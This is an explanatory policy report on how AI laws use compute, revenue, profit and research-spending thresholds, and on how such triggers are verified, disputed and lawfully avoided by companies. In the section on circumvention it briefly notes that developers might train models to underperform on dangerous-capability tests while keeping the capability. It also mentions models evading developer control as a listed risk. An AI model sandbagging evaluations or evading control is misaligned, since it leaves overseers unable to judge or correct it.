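# Economic and capability triggers for AI policy: how each is verified, manipulated and enforced

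## What an AI trigger is and what makes one enforceable

An AI trigger is a clause in a law, contract or treaty that imposes a duty once a stated condition holds. Economic triggers have conditions about money or the economy, such as a developer's yearly revenue passing $500 million or national job losses passing a set rate. Economic triggers that rest on a company's own accounts (its revenue, profit or research spending) are called financial triggers. Capability triggers have conditions about what an AI system can do, such as whether it can give expert help to someone making a biological weapon. The threshold is the value that a measured quantity has to pass.

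Legislators relied on thresholds long before AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested in 2024, gives some American examples. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under federal labour law, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Thresholds are harder to use for AI. Revenue is fairly easy to check but is only loosely related to danger. Many legislators worry about dangerous capabilities, which are hard to measure and often visible only to the company that built the model.

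### The five parts

A complete trigger has five parts: a quantity to measure, a threshold, a method of measurement, a decider and a consequence. The method specifies which accounting rules or test to use, over what period and under what conditions. The decider is the person or body whose finding settles whether the threshold has been met, and the consequence is the duty that follows. If a clause leaves any of these out, somebody else fills them in, usually the company that the clause regulates.

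California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, contains a trigger of each kind. Its revenue clause, in AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025), makes a company that trains very large models a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The clause states the quantity and the threshold clearly, but its method of measurement specifies only the year and no accounting standard. No agency certifies the figure. The company determines its own status, and a court would rule on it only if the state's attorney general sued. The consequence is a set of publication and reporting duties, chiefly to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.

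The capability clause sits inside that framework. The developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model evading its developer's control. The Act specifies the quantity, but the developer sets the threshold, picks the test, interprets the result and chooses the safeguards. Nothing in the clause stops it from setting the threshold high. The state can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about following it, but the attorney general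 cannot enforce a level of capability because the Act doesn't set one.

A capability clause can let a public body decide whether the trigger has been met. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may designate a model as posing "systemic risk" based on a finding about the model's capabilities or impact.

### Five tests of a workable trigger

Bommasani and colleagues propose three practical tests for a threshold. The first is determination time, the moment when anyone can first measure the quantity. A developer can estimate training compute (the number of computing operations used in training) before training starts, because it has to budget for it. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and figures on downstream impact only after release. This timing limits the duties that a clause can sensibly impose. For example, a rule about handling training data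 cannot depend on a number that the developer learns a year after training. Revenue does moderately well on this test when the clause uses the figure for the preceding calendar year, as SB 53 does, although a startup planning a long training run may not know whether it will be above the threshold when the run ends.

Measurability covers both how hard the quantity is to measure and how much people agree on how to measure it. Without that agreement, disputes over measurement can stall implementation.

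A trigger is externally verifiable if someone other than the regulated party can measure the quantity it uses. Citing an earlier AI policy in New York, Bommasani and colleagues warn that a policy may fail through "widespread null compliance" when the regulated company alone determines whether it is in scope.

California then wrote all three tests into SB 53. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the Act's definitions. It has to consider how early a developer can know its status, how complex the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The legislature would still have to make any change to the definitions.

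Two further tests matter to whoever enforces the clause. One is how easily the regulated party can change the figure. In its comments on the draft of the California Report, LawAI, a legal research institute, asked for definitions that are "resilient to circumvention". A quantity that is easy to measure can also be easy to change. Earning less revenue costs a company money, but booking the same revenue in another company may not. A developer that cuts training compute to stay out of scope generally gets a weaker model. A test score is probably the easiest of these to change. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, raises the possibility that developers will train models to underperform on measures of dangerous capability without removing the capability.

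The other test is whether an outsider can rule on a dispute about the figure. A figure can pass this test without being externally verifiable. Nobody outside a private company can see its revenue, but once a court has the books, an accountant can show that one side's number is wrong. Capability results can have the opposite problem. Two competent teams with full access to a model may test it differently and reach different conclusions, with no accepted standard for deciding which of them erred.

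That distinction helps explain an apparent conflict between the two sources. Bommasani and colleagues cite risk evaluations as an example of something outsiders can reproduce, and note that checking compute may require monitoring computing facilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* instead describes evaluations as much harder to verify than compute. Both seem right about different things. An outsider with access can rerun a test more easily than reconstruct a training run, but a disagreement about the number of operations used in training has a correct answer, at least once the parties agree on what to count.

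### Compute as a stand-in for capability

A compute threshold is a trigger based on the number of operations that a developer used to train a model. It measures an input, and legislators use it as a proxy for capability. The arithmetic is roughly

operations ≈ number of chips × seconds of training × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice.

Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% of that speed. The cluster performs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and needs about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53. The developer knows most of these inputs before it begins. If it rents the chips, the cloud company, which bills by the chip-hour, also knows most of them.

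*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists the advantages of using compute as a trigger: it correlates with capability, developers need it to build the most advanced models, and it can be measured as a number that a developer can estimate beforehand and others can check afterwards. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold excludes universities and small firms without an explicit exemption.

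Direct capability tests compare badly on nearly every count. The results arrive only after the developer has paid for training. Thorough testing is slow and expensive, and no standard method exists. Tests can show that a model has a capability, but showing that it lacks one is far harder, which is a serious defect in a clause whose whole effect depends on a yes-or-no answer.

Training compute has become a less reliable proxy for capability, though. The same article cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵. Refinements after the main training run can add the equivalent of a 5- to 30-fold increase in compute at small cost. Developers have also shifted effort towards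 using more compute when a model answers, which a training threshold does not count. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell under the 10²⁶ threshold, although US government testing had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its safeguards) than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The same model can also have three different totals for training compute, depending on what is counted. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk data. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, and the EU Act also includes the generation of synthetic training data.

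Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be used alone and works best, if at all, as a low-effort first filter to identify developers who may deserve a closer look. LawAI, which is more favourable to compute thresholds, also treats them as an initial filter.

### The triggers now in law

Compute is the most common way for laws to define a frontier model, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, and all four of the laws below use it. The three American states share their definitions almost word for word, though New York adopted them late. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the governor first signed it in December 2025, identified covered developers by what they spent on compute. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes the agreement to replace that test with one based on revenue, and the amended bill, the New York State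 Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains no cost test. Illinois adopted the same two thresholds, and its engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

| Law | Condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties if revenue, with affiliates, also exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year | In force since 1 January 2026 |
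| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same two thresholds | Amendment signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two thresholds | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | "High-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations; or designation by the Commission | Adopted June 2024; applicable since 2 August 2025 |

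The California date comes from Center Forward (2026), the New York dates from the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois dates from Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

Congress could still preempt the state laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. In late October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still described all three state laws as enacted.

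### Revenue, company size or capability

Policymakers and their advisers disagree on what a trigger should measure. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) favour revenue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. They write for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, and their stated aim is to keep startups out of scope.

They make much of their case by criticizing the alternatives. Training cost, they argue, is often impossible to assign to anyone. If one developer spends $10 million refining a model that another developer spent $40 million pre-training, the first has built either a $10 million model or a $50 million one. Their best example is a small DeepSeek model that builds on Meta's Llama. They estimate that its final training run cost under $1,000, but that the total is close to $1 billion if all the related research by both companies is included. The $100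 million threshold that legislators have proposed falls between those two figures.

They object that compute thresholds go out of date faster than a regulator can revise them. Their example is a 2023 proposal to require government approval for models above one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a level that most commercial models now exceed. The example is only an analogy, because a parameter count doesn't measure compute, but defenders of compute as a proxy concede that it has the same problem.

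Revenue, by contrast, comes only when a company has a product that people pay for, and a company with enough revenue can afford lawyers and auditors. Appenzeller and Perault admit that the level of the threshold matters. A Colorado proposal that set it at $5 million would have covered many startups, while a Texas proposal set it at $100 billion. They also accept that even substantial revenue can be misleading, since training costs may use up most of it.

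This is a good argument about who can bear the cost of compliance, but a much weaker one about who creates the risk. A laboratory can train a dangerous model and use it internally before selling anything, and a pure revenue trigger would miss that laboratory.

Bommasani and colleagues make roughly this point against generic measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a small entity can build a hugely influential model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were themselves small by some ordinary measures, such as head count, when the California Report appeared in June 2025. A size threshold can also cover a large established company from another industry that is only trying AI out, because company-wide figures do not separate the AI business from the rest. Bommasani and colleagues recommend matching the threshold to the purpose of the rule, and they agree with a16z that head count or revenue may be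 the right measure when the purpose is to shelter startups.

The state laws combine the two approaches by imposing their heaviest duties only on developers that meet both conditions. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue and no frontier model is not covered, which answers half of the California Report's objection. The other half still applies, because a developer with little revenue has only the lighter duties, and one that trains a capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations has none. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation.

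Others would define the covered models by capability, which corresponds more closely to the harm these laws are meant to prevent. LawAI calls capability evaluations "a particularly promising complement" to compute. Bommasani and colleagues also find thresholds based on risk evaluations promising, but they leave open which evaluations to trust. The EU has gone furthest in this direction. Besides compute, the Commission may weigh benchmark results, the size of the training data, energy use and reach, including whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to models that these measures do not identify. In California, New York and Illinois, no test result can bring a developer into scope.

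## Choosing a financial figure and reading it from the accounts

A financial trigger can use total revenue, revenue from AI alone, operating profit, net profit or research spending. A company's income statement starts with revenue and subtracts operating costs, including research, to reach operating profit. It then adjusts for interest, tax and changes in the value of certain financial instruments to reach net profit. Income statements often don't list revenue from AI separately.

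For an AI developer, these figures can be very far apart even when all of them are correct and cover the same period. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. (An S-1 is the registration statement a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC, before selling shares to the American public.)

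### What an audit certifies

An auditor is an independent accounting firm that the company hires and pays. It gives an opinion on whether the annual financial statements present the company's position and results fairly, "in all material respects", under a named set of rules, which in the United States is usually generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). The auditor tests samples of transactions, confirms balances with outsiders such as banks, and examines management's estimates. These checks provide "reasonable assurance", the profession's term for a high level of confidence that falls short of a guarantee.

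A material error is one large enough to influence somebody who relies on the accounts. Auditors set a threshold for this, and for a company without steady profits a common rule of thumb is 0.5% to 1% of revenue. At 1%, an auditor could give a clean opinion on reported revenue of $498 million when the true figure was $502 million. That error would hardly matter to an investor, but under a $500 million trigger it would change which duties apply.

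The auditor's opinion covers the annual statements and their notes. Quarterly figures get a lighter review at most. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the interim accounts in Anthropic's filing of 2 November were unaudited. The opinion also does not cover "adjusted" profit or "run-rate" revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), although companies quote both freely. The SEC does not vouch for the numbers either. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not judged the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy.

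An ordinary audit also does not establish whether a company meets a statutory definition. A legislature could close that gap by requiring a one-page schedule showing the figure the trigger uses, with an auditor's opinion on it and a much smaller tolerance for error than in an ordinary audit. This would be cheap because auditing standards already provide for a report on a single item.

### SB 53's revenue test, phrase by phrase

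SB 53's heaviest duties apply only if a developer and its affiliates together had "annual gross revenues" above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the difficulties below also arise in New York and Illinois.

The word "annual" rules out run-rate figures. A startup that sold $60 million of services in December has a run rate of $720 million, but it is under the threshold if it sold only $300 million over the whole year.

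The Act doesn't define "gross revenues". The phrase most naturally means sales before any deduction for costs, so a developer can lose billions and still exceed the threshold. The Act doesn't limit the figure to sales of AI products or to customers in California. It also doesn't set an accounting standard, which matters most when a partner makes the sale.

An "affiliate" is anyone who directly or indirectly controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. All of Alphabet's advertising revenue therefore counts toward Google DeepMind's total. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, but a stake without control would not add their revenue to Anthropic's.

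When affiliates have a parent company, its consolidated accounts normally give the combined figure, excluding sales within the group. The Act refers to what the companies "collectively" had and doesn't mention consolidation. Suppose a parent earns $300 million from outside customers and pays its own AI laboratory $250 million for services. Adding up the two companies' separate accounts gives $550 million, while the consolidated accounts show $300 million. The consolidated figure is surely more sensible, but the drafters could have specified it in a few words. If one person owns two companies directly, there may be no consolidated accounts, and someone has to calculate the combined figure without an auditor.

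"Preceding calendar year" means January to December. Many companies end their financial year on another date (Microsoft's ends on 30 June), so their audited annual figure covers a different twelve months. They would have to work out the calendar-year figure from quarterly ones.

Using the previous year's revenue also delays the trigger when a company is growing quickly. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. If SB 53 had been in force throughout 2025, Anthropic would have had only the lighter duties all year, even though it took in $1.163 billion in the first six months.

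A smaller timing problem arises each January, when a new status takes effect before the previous year's accounts are finished. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubted that Anthropic could have produced full third-quarter statements to the required standard within 26 days, and the company filed them after 33. A full-year audit generally takes longer, so a developer close to the threshold may spend the first weeks of the year acting on an estimate.

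The $500 million threshold does not rise with inflation. The Act also has no rule for converting foreign currency, so a developer that keeps its books in euros could be over the threshold at the year's average exchange rate but under it at the 31 December rate.

### Gross and net revenue

Developers sell much of their AI through cloud companies, and they can count these sales in two ways. Under gross reporting, a developer counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. Under net reporting, it counts only the share it keeps. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* reports that Anthropic counts the full value of Claude sales through its partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) also found that Anthropic reports cloud-marketplace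 sales gross in its registration statement.

Under US rules, the choice depends on whether the developer is the principal in the sale or an agent. A principal controls the service before the customer receives it. Signs of control include responsibility to the customer for delivering the service and freedom to set its price. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC. An auditor checks whether the company's conclusion is reasonable under the rules and whether the company applies the policy consistently, so an auditor could give either answer a clean opinion.

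That freedom can decide whether SB 53's strictest duties apply. Take a developer with $400 million of direct sales and another $400 million sold through a cloud partner, of which it keeps 20%:

- gross revenue = $400 million + $400 million = $800 million
- net revenue = $400 million + (20% × $400 million) = $480 million

The developer has the same customers, models and cash in both cases. Its operating profit is also the same, because gross reporting adds $320 million to both revenue and costs. But the higher revenue may change its status under the revenue test.

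The example depends on the developer keeping a small share of sales. Anthropic seems to keep far more. A source told Axios that net reporting would lower its revenue by about 6% to 10%. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, so the cloud companies probably keep about 12% to 20% of those sales. For a smaller developer on similar terms, the choice between gross and net reporting would matter only if gross revenue were between $500 million and roughly $555 million. On the terms in the example, the upper limit would be about $833 million.

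SB 53's word "gross" might seem to settle the matter, but I would not expect both sides to read it the same way.

The developer can argue that gross revenue means the revenue reported in its accounts before costs are deducted, which is $480 million under its accounting policy. The attorney general can answer that customers paid $800 million for the developer's models and that the legislature chose the word "gross" deliberately. Tying the phrase to a named accounting standard would favour the developer's reading, while defining it as what customers paid, whoever collected the money, would favour the state's.

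### Revenue from AI alone

A trigger limited to AI revenue would meet the California Report's objection to company-wide figures. The restriction changes almost nothing for a specialist such as Anthropic, whose revenue comes from metered use of its models and from subscriptions. It is hard to apply to large companies with many products.

Listed companies in the United States must break down revenue by business segment in a note that the auditor's opinion covers. But the segments follow how management runs the company, and the auditor is not required to make them match a legislator's categories. Alphabet's segments are Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets, and AI contributes to more than one.

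Someone then has to decide how much of a mixed product's price counts as AI revenue. Suppose 20 million people pay $30 a month for office software that includes an AI assistant. The software brings in $7.2 billion a year. If the company assigns 5% of the price to the assistant, it has $360 million of AI revenue, and at 10% it has $720 million. Accounting rules generally split a bundle's price according to what each distinct part would sell for separately, but a company that never sells the assistant separately has to estimate that price. Advertising revenue is even harder to divide, because when a model helps choose which advertisements people see, there is a case for counting all of the resulting revenue as AI revenue and a case for counting none.

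### Operating profit and net profit

Using profit avoids the dispute over gross and net sales but introduces worse disputes. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly once had a contract that defined artificial general intelligence by $100 billion in profits.

The table uses Rijo's figures for Anthropic and takes the company's 2025 operating loss from Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*, which cites Reuters' reporting on a draft prospectus. OpenAI's figures come from Zitron (2026), *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Zitron saw the company's audited financial documents, and the Financial Times verified them independently.

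| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.78 billion | $8.84 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | $60.35 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.585 billion | $8.06 billion | $41.965 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | $693 million | $80.748 billion |

About $34 billion of Anthropic's net loss in 2025 was an accounting charge on financing that could later convert into shares. For example, a company might borrow $1 billion through notes that investors can exchange for a fixed number of its shares. If the shares triple in value, the notes may be worth about $3 billion. A company that reports the notes at their current value then records a $2 billion loss, even though it has paid out no cash. Anthropic's charge for such changes was $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026.

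A net profit trigger would therefore have moved in the wrong direction, becoming less likely to apply as Anthropic's rising valuation increased its reported losses. Once such notes turn into shares, the charges stop, and net profit can improve sharply with no change in the business.

A clause based on "net profit" also needs to specify whether the figure includes the share belonging to other holders of interests in the group. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $60.35 billion with that share and $38.53 billion without it, so a clause that left this out would leave $21.8 billion open to dispute. Zitron found a similar deduction in the 2024 accounts unclear, but consolidated accounts routinely divide results among owners this way, so the deduction is not suspicious in itself.

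Operating profit excludes the charge on the notes and is the better of the two measures, but it can still change sign within months. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, while revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. Rijo reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented on short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Without the donation charges, it would have reported a profit of about $1.4 billion.

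Management also estimates how long equipment will last. A developer that buys $10 billion of chips and spreads the cost evenly over four years has a yearly expense of $2.5 billion. Over six years, the yearly expense is $1.67 billion, so the longer estimate adds about $830 million to annual operating profit. An auditor will challenge an implausible estimate, but may well accept either four or six years.

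Companies also publish their own profit measures. Anthropic reported an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026, excluding employees' share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash over the same period. Mowshowitz concludes from the cash flow and the nature of the charge on the notes that Anthropic is profitable. That is a reasonable view of the business, but a court applying a clause about operating profit would have to start from the $693 million loss.

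Profit is a sensible measure for a clause about tax or sharing gains, which depends on ability to pay, but it is a poor way to identify the developers of powerful models. A trigger set at any positive annual profit, operating or net, would have missed OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 and Anthropic in 2025.

### Research spending

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose regulating the company rather than each model, with regulation triggered when a company spends around $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Unlike a revenue trigger, a spending trigger can cover a laboratory before it has much to sell.

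Anthropic's accounts for 2024 support their case. Its revenue of $386 million was below SB 53's threshold, but its operating loss of $2.98 billion implies that it spent nearly $3.4 billion on operations, including about $2.4 billion on compute and infrastructure. Some of that compute served paying customers, but research spending was almost certainly above $1 billion. The spending trigger would have applied a year before the revenue trigger.

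AI research spending is hard to measure from a company's accounts. GAAP requires companies to disclose the total research and development cost they charge against income each year, and the audit covers that total, but they don't have to separate AI research from the rest. A carmaker or drug company could report $5 billion of research, and only its internal records would show how much went to AI.

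Even specialist developers present their costs differently. OpenAI's research and development line was $19.18 billion in 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, which Zitron takes to be mostly the cost of training models. Anthropic's operating expenses for that year included $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. Its total operating expenses account for the whole gap between its revenue and its operating loss, so the compute line appears to cover both training models and running them for customers. That line is therefore not comparable with OpenAI's research line.

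"Spending" is also ambiguous. Suppose a laboratory pays its researchers $300 million and buys $2 billion of chips that it expects to use for five years. It has paid out $2.3 billion in cash, but its accounts show a research expense of only $700 million because they include one fifth of the cost of the chips. The laboratory is above Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold if spending means cash paid, and below it if spending means research expense. A competitor that rents the same computing power would record the rent as an expense immediately. International accounting standards also require companies to treat some development costs as an asset and spread them over later years.

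The proposal is still workable, but without statutory rules each company would decide for itself how to calculate its AI research costs. A statute could require companies to count cash payments for salaries, rented computing and equipment used to develop AI models, and state how to divide a cluster's cost between training and customer use. An auditor could then report on a schedule prepared under those rules.

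### Getting accounts that a company has not published

Anthropic disclosed its finances because it wanted to sell shares. It listed in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), five months after SpaceX, the parent of the AI developer xAI. Google, Meta and Microsoft have published audited accounts for years. OpenAI is the main exception among the large American developers, though Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, expected it to list next year. Smaller private laboratories generally publish no accounts either.

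Audited accounts often exist anyway, as OpenAI's do, because large investors and lenders tend to insist on them, but regulators have difficulty getting access. The simplest remedy is to require every developer above the compute threshold to send a regulator its accounts, or an audited statement of the relevant figure, in confidence each year. SB 53 has no such requirement for revenue. Britain goes further and makes private companies file accounts on a public register, although a British subsidiary's accounts may reveal little about an American parent.

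California's attorney general can also subpoena documents before bringing a lawsuit, but needs some reason to investigate first. State tax officials already hold returns that show gross receipts, but confidentiality rules limit what they can share, so the legislature would have to authorise sharing them with the attorney general. The companies on a tax return may also differ from the affiliates that SB 53 counts.

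A developer's business partners hold much of the same information. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Dina, and three cloud companies run the marketplaces that now carry nearly half of its sales. Microsoft's records should also include the $17.2 billion of OpenAI's 2025 expenses that Zitron found in the accounts. By subpoenaing a few companies, an investigator could check a private developer's revenue or computing costs without relying entirely on the developer's own books.

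## Stopping companies from staying below a financial threshold

A company can deliberately keep a figure under a threshold even when its accounts are accurate and audited. Most ways of doing this are lawful, and multinationals have long used them to reduce tax. They work better on profit than on revenue, and better on one company's accounts than on its group's combined accounts.

### Lawful ways to lower a figure

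Profit shifting means booking profit in a different company or country from the one that earned it. Companies usually do this through transfer prices, which are the prices related companies charge each other for goods, services, loans or rights. Suppose an AI developer takes in $1 billion a year from customers and has costs of $900 million. If a sister company abroad raises the management fee it charges the developer by $60 million, the developer's profit falls from $100 million to $40 million. The developer's revenue and the group's combined profit do not change.

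Tax law limits profit shifting between related companies through the arm's length principle, which requires them to charge each other what unrelated companies would. Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, note that tax agencies struggle to enforce the principle and that it often has no clear meaning for intangible assets. It is hard to apply to frontier models because developers rarely sell them outright and there is no market price for comparison.

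A developer can also transfer its patents, algorithms or model weights to an affiliate in a low-tax country and pay royalties to use them. This reduces the developer's profit, but not its revenue unless the affiliate also takes over the customer contracts.

A company can lower its financial figures by splitting its business. An affiliate rule, which adds together the figures of companies under common control, undoes this only if the same owner controls both parts. For example, a developer could sell an independent distributor the exclusive right to market its models for $450 million a year. The distributor might collect $2 billion from customers, but the developer would be under SB 53's $500 million threshold.

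Companies have to record revenue when they deliver a service, so they can't leave December's sales out of December's accounts, but they can deliver later. A developer expecting $510 million in revenue could stay below a $500 million threshold by postponing a $15 million licence from late December to early January, finishing the year at $495 million. The $15 million then counts towards the next year, so a growing company has to postpone more each year to stay below the threshold.

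Reclassifying spending matters most for a trigger based on research costs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of a stronger model used to help train V3. The paper also describes a loophole in any rule that exempts free, openly available resources. A developer could release a half-finished model to the public, download it again and count only the cost of finishing it.

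| Method | One company's revenue | One company's profit | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer prices | Changes only on sales to affiliates | Falls | No change |
| Moving intellectual property to an affiliate | Falls only if customers pay the affiliate | Falls | No change |
| Splitting the business between affiliates | Falls | Usually falls | No change |
| Handing sales to an independent company | Falls | Usually falls | Falls |
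| Delaying sales | Falls for that year | Falls for that year | Falls for that year |
| Reclassifying spending | No change | Usually no change | Reported research spending falls |

Profit is easier to manipulate than revenue because it depends on costs, and a corporate group sets many of its internal costs itself. A sale to an outside customer also appears in the customer's records, and the customer has no reason to help disguise it. Profit is also usually much smaller than revenue, so a modest change in costs can change profit by a large percentage. In the first example, the extra fee was 6% of the developer's revenue but 60% of its profit.

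### How much profit multinationals shift

Company accounts do not identify shifted profit, so economists have to infer it. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) compared foreign-owned and local companies within each tax haven. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned companies booked about $8 of pre-tax profit for every $1 of wages, while local companies booked about 50 cents. The study assumes that the ratios would have been equal without profit shifting and counts the excess as shifted profit.

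Across all havens this came to $616 billion, or 36% of the profits that multinationals made outside their home countries. Tørsløv and his co-authors found that differences in capital could explain at most a tenth of the excess, so it does not arise mainly because foreign companies in havens are in businesses that need more machinery and fewer staff. A separate estimate, based on unusually large payments of royalties, interest and management fees into havens, gave a similar total of $649 billion.

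Gidron and colleagues extended the series to 2023 and found that multinationals shifted $1,038 billion that year, or 34% of their foreign profits. American multinationals accounted for the whole decline in that share since 2018. Their share fell from more than half in 2018, just after the United States cut its corporate tax rate and added rules against profit shifting, to 41% in 2023. The share for other countries' companies rose from 27% to 31% over the same period.

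These estimates concern tax, and a trigger can avoid much of the problem by using a group's consolidated worldwide profit, in which internal payments cancel out. Tørsløv and colleagues show that a large commercial database correctly gave Apple's worldwide profit for 2016 as €55.3 billion, but the profits it listed for Apple's individual subsidiaries added up to only €2.0 billion. The database had no profit figures for subsidiaries in the United States or in tax havens, so a regulator relying on subsidiaries' public filings would have missed nearly all of Apple's profit.

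### Companies that stop just below a threshold

Consolidation doesn't help when the whole group stays small, or appears to. Economists look for this by counting companies on either side of a size threshold. The number of companies normally falls smoothly as size increases, so a surplus just below the threshold (known as bunching) suggests that some companies have kept themselves under it.

In Spain, a special tax unit with more auditors per company monitors businesses that report more than €6 million in revenue. Tax rates are the same above and below that level, so the only reason to stay below it is to avoid scrutiny. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) studied the accounts of more than 80% of registered Spanish businesses with revenue of €3 million to €9 million between 1995 and 2007, and found a clear cluster of companies just below €6 million. The companies that moved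 below the threshold had lowered their reported revenue by an estimated €276,000 to €520,000 each, or 4.6% to 8.7% of the threshold.

The study looked at these companies' costs to find out whether they were selling less or only reporting less. If they had simply held back production, materials and wages would both have made up a smaller share of revenue just below the threshold than just above it. Wages fitted that pattern, but materials made up a larger share below the threshold. This suggests that companies below it were overstating their purchases and under-reporting their wage bills, both of which reduce tax. Lower production alone would not produce this combination, but the comparison can't show how much of the bunching was misreporting.

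Bunching was also stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among shops and restaurants, even though manufacturers and wholesalers sell to other businesses, which leaves more of a paper trail. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez take this to mean that extra auditors achieve most where there are records to cross-check, so companies with those records have the most to gain from avoiding the auditors.

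The second threshold is closer to the AI case because it applies to large multinationals and uses the revenue of the whole group. Since 2016, groups with revenue above €750 million have had to give tax authorities a confidential report on their activities in each country. *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting* (Hugger, 2024) compared the distribution of companies in 2010–2014 with that in 2016–2018. After the rule took effect, about 28% more companies than expected had revenue between 90% and 100% of the threshold. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 8% to 47%, and an earlier study by Joshi found no significant effect. Hugger thinks Joshi's test looked at too wide a band of revenue.

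The effect was stronger among private companies and those that were already aggressive about tax. In an earlier version of the study, Hugger (2019) also found more bunching among types of company that could easily adjust their revenue. A count of companies below the threshold doesn't show how each one stayed there, and some had good reasons. The phone maker HTC's revenue fell from 233% of the threshold to 93% after it sold much of its business to Google in 2017, and Hugger notes that such sales may have nothing to do with reporting rules.

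In the United States, a listed company whose public float (the market value of the shares held by outside investors) is below $75 million does not have to hire an outside auditor to attest to its internal controls (Cato Institute, 2022). Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, found significant bunching at this threshold and two others. According to Columbia Business School, companies stayed below by changing their actual mix of debt and shares. Dhammika Dharmapala, a law professor at the University of Chicago, estimated that companies near the $75 million threshold cut their float by only about $1.7 million. The bunching seems to have largely disappeared after 2009.

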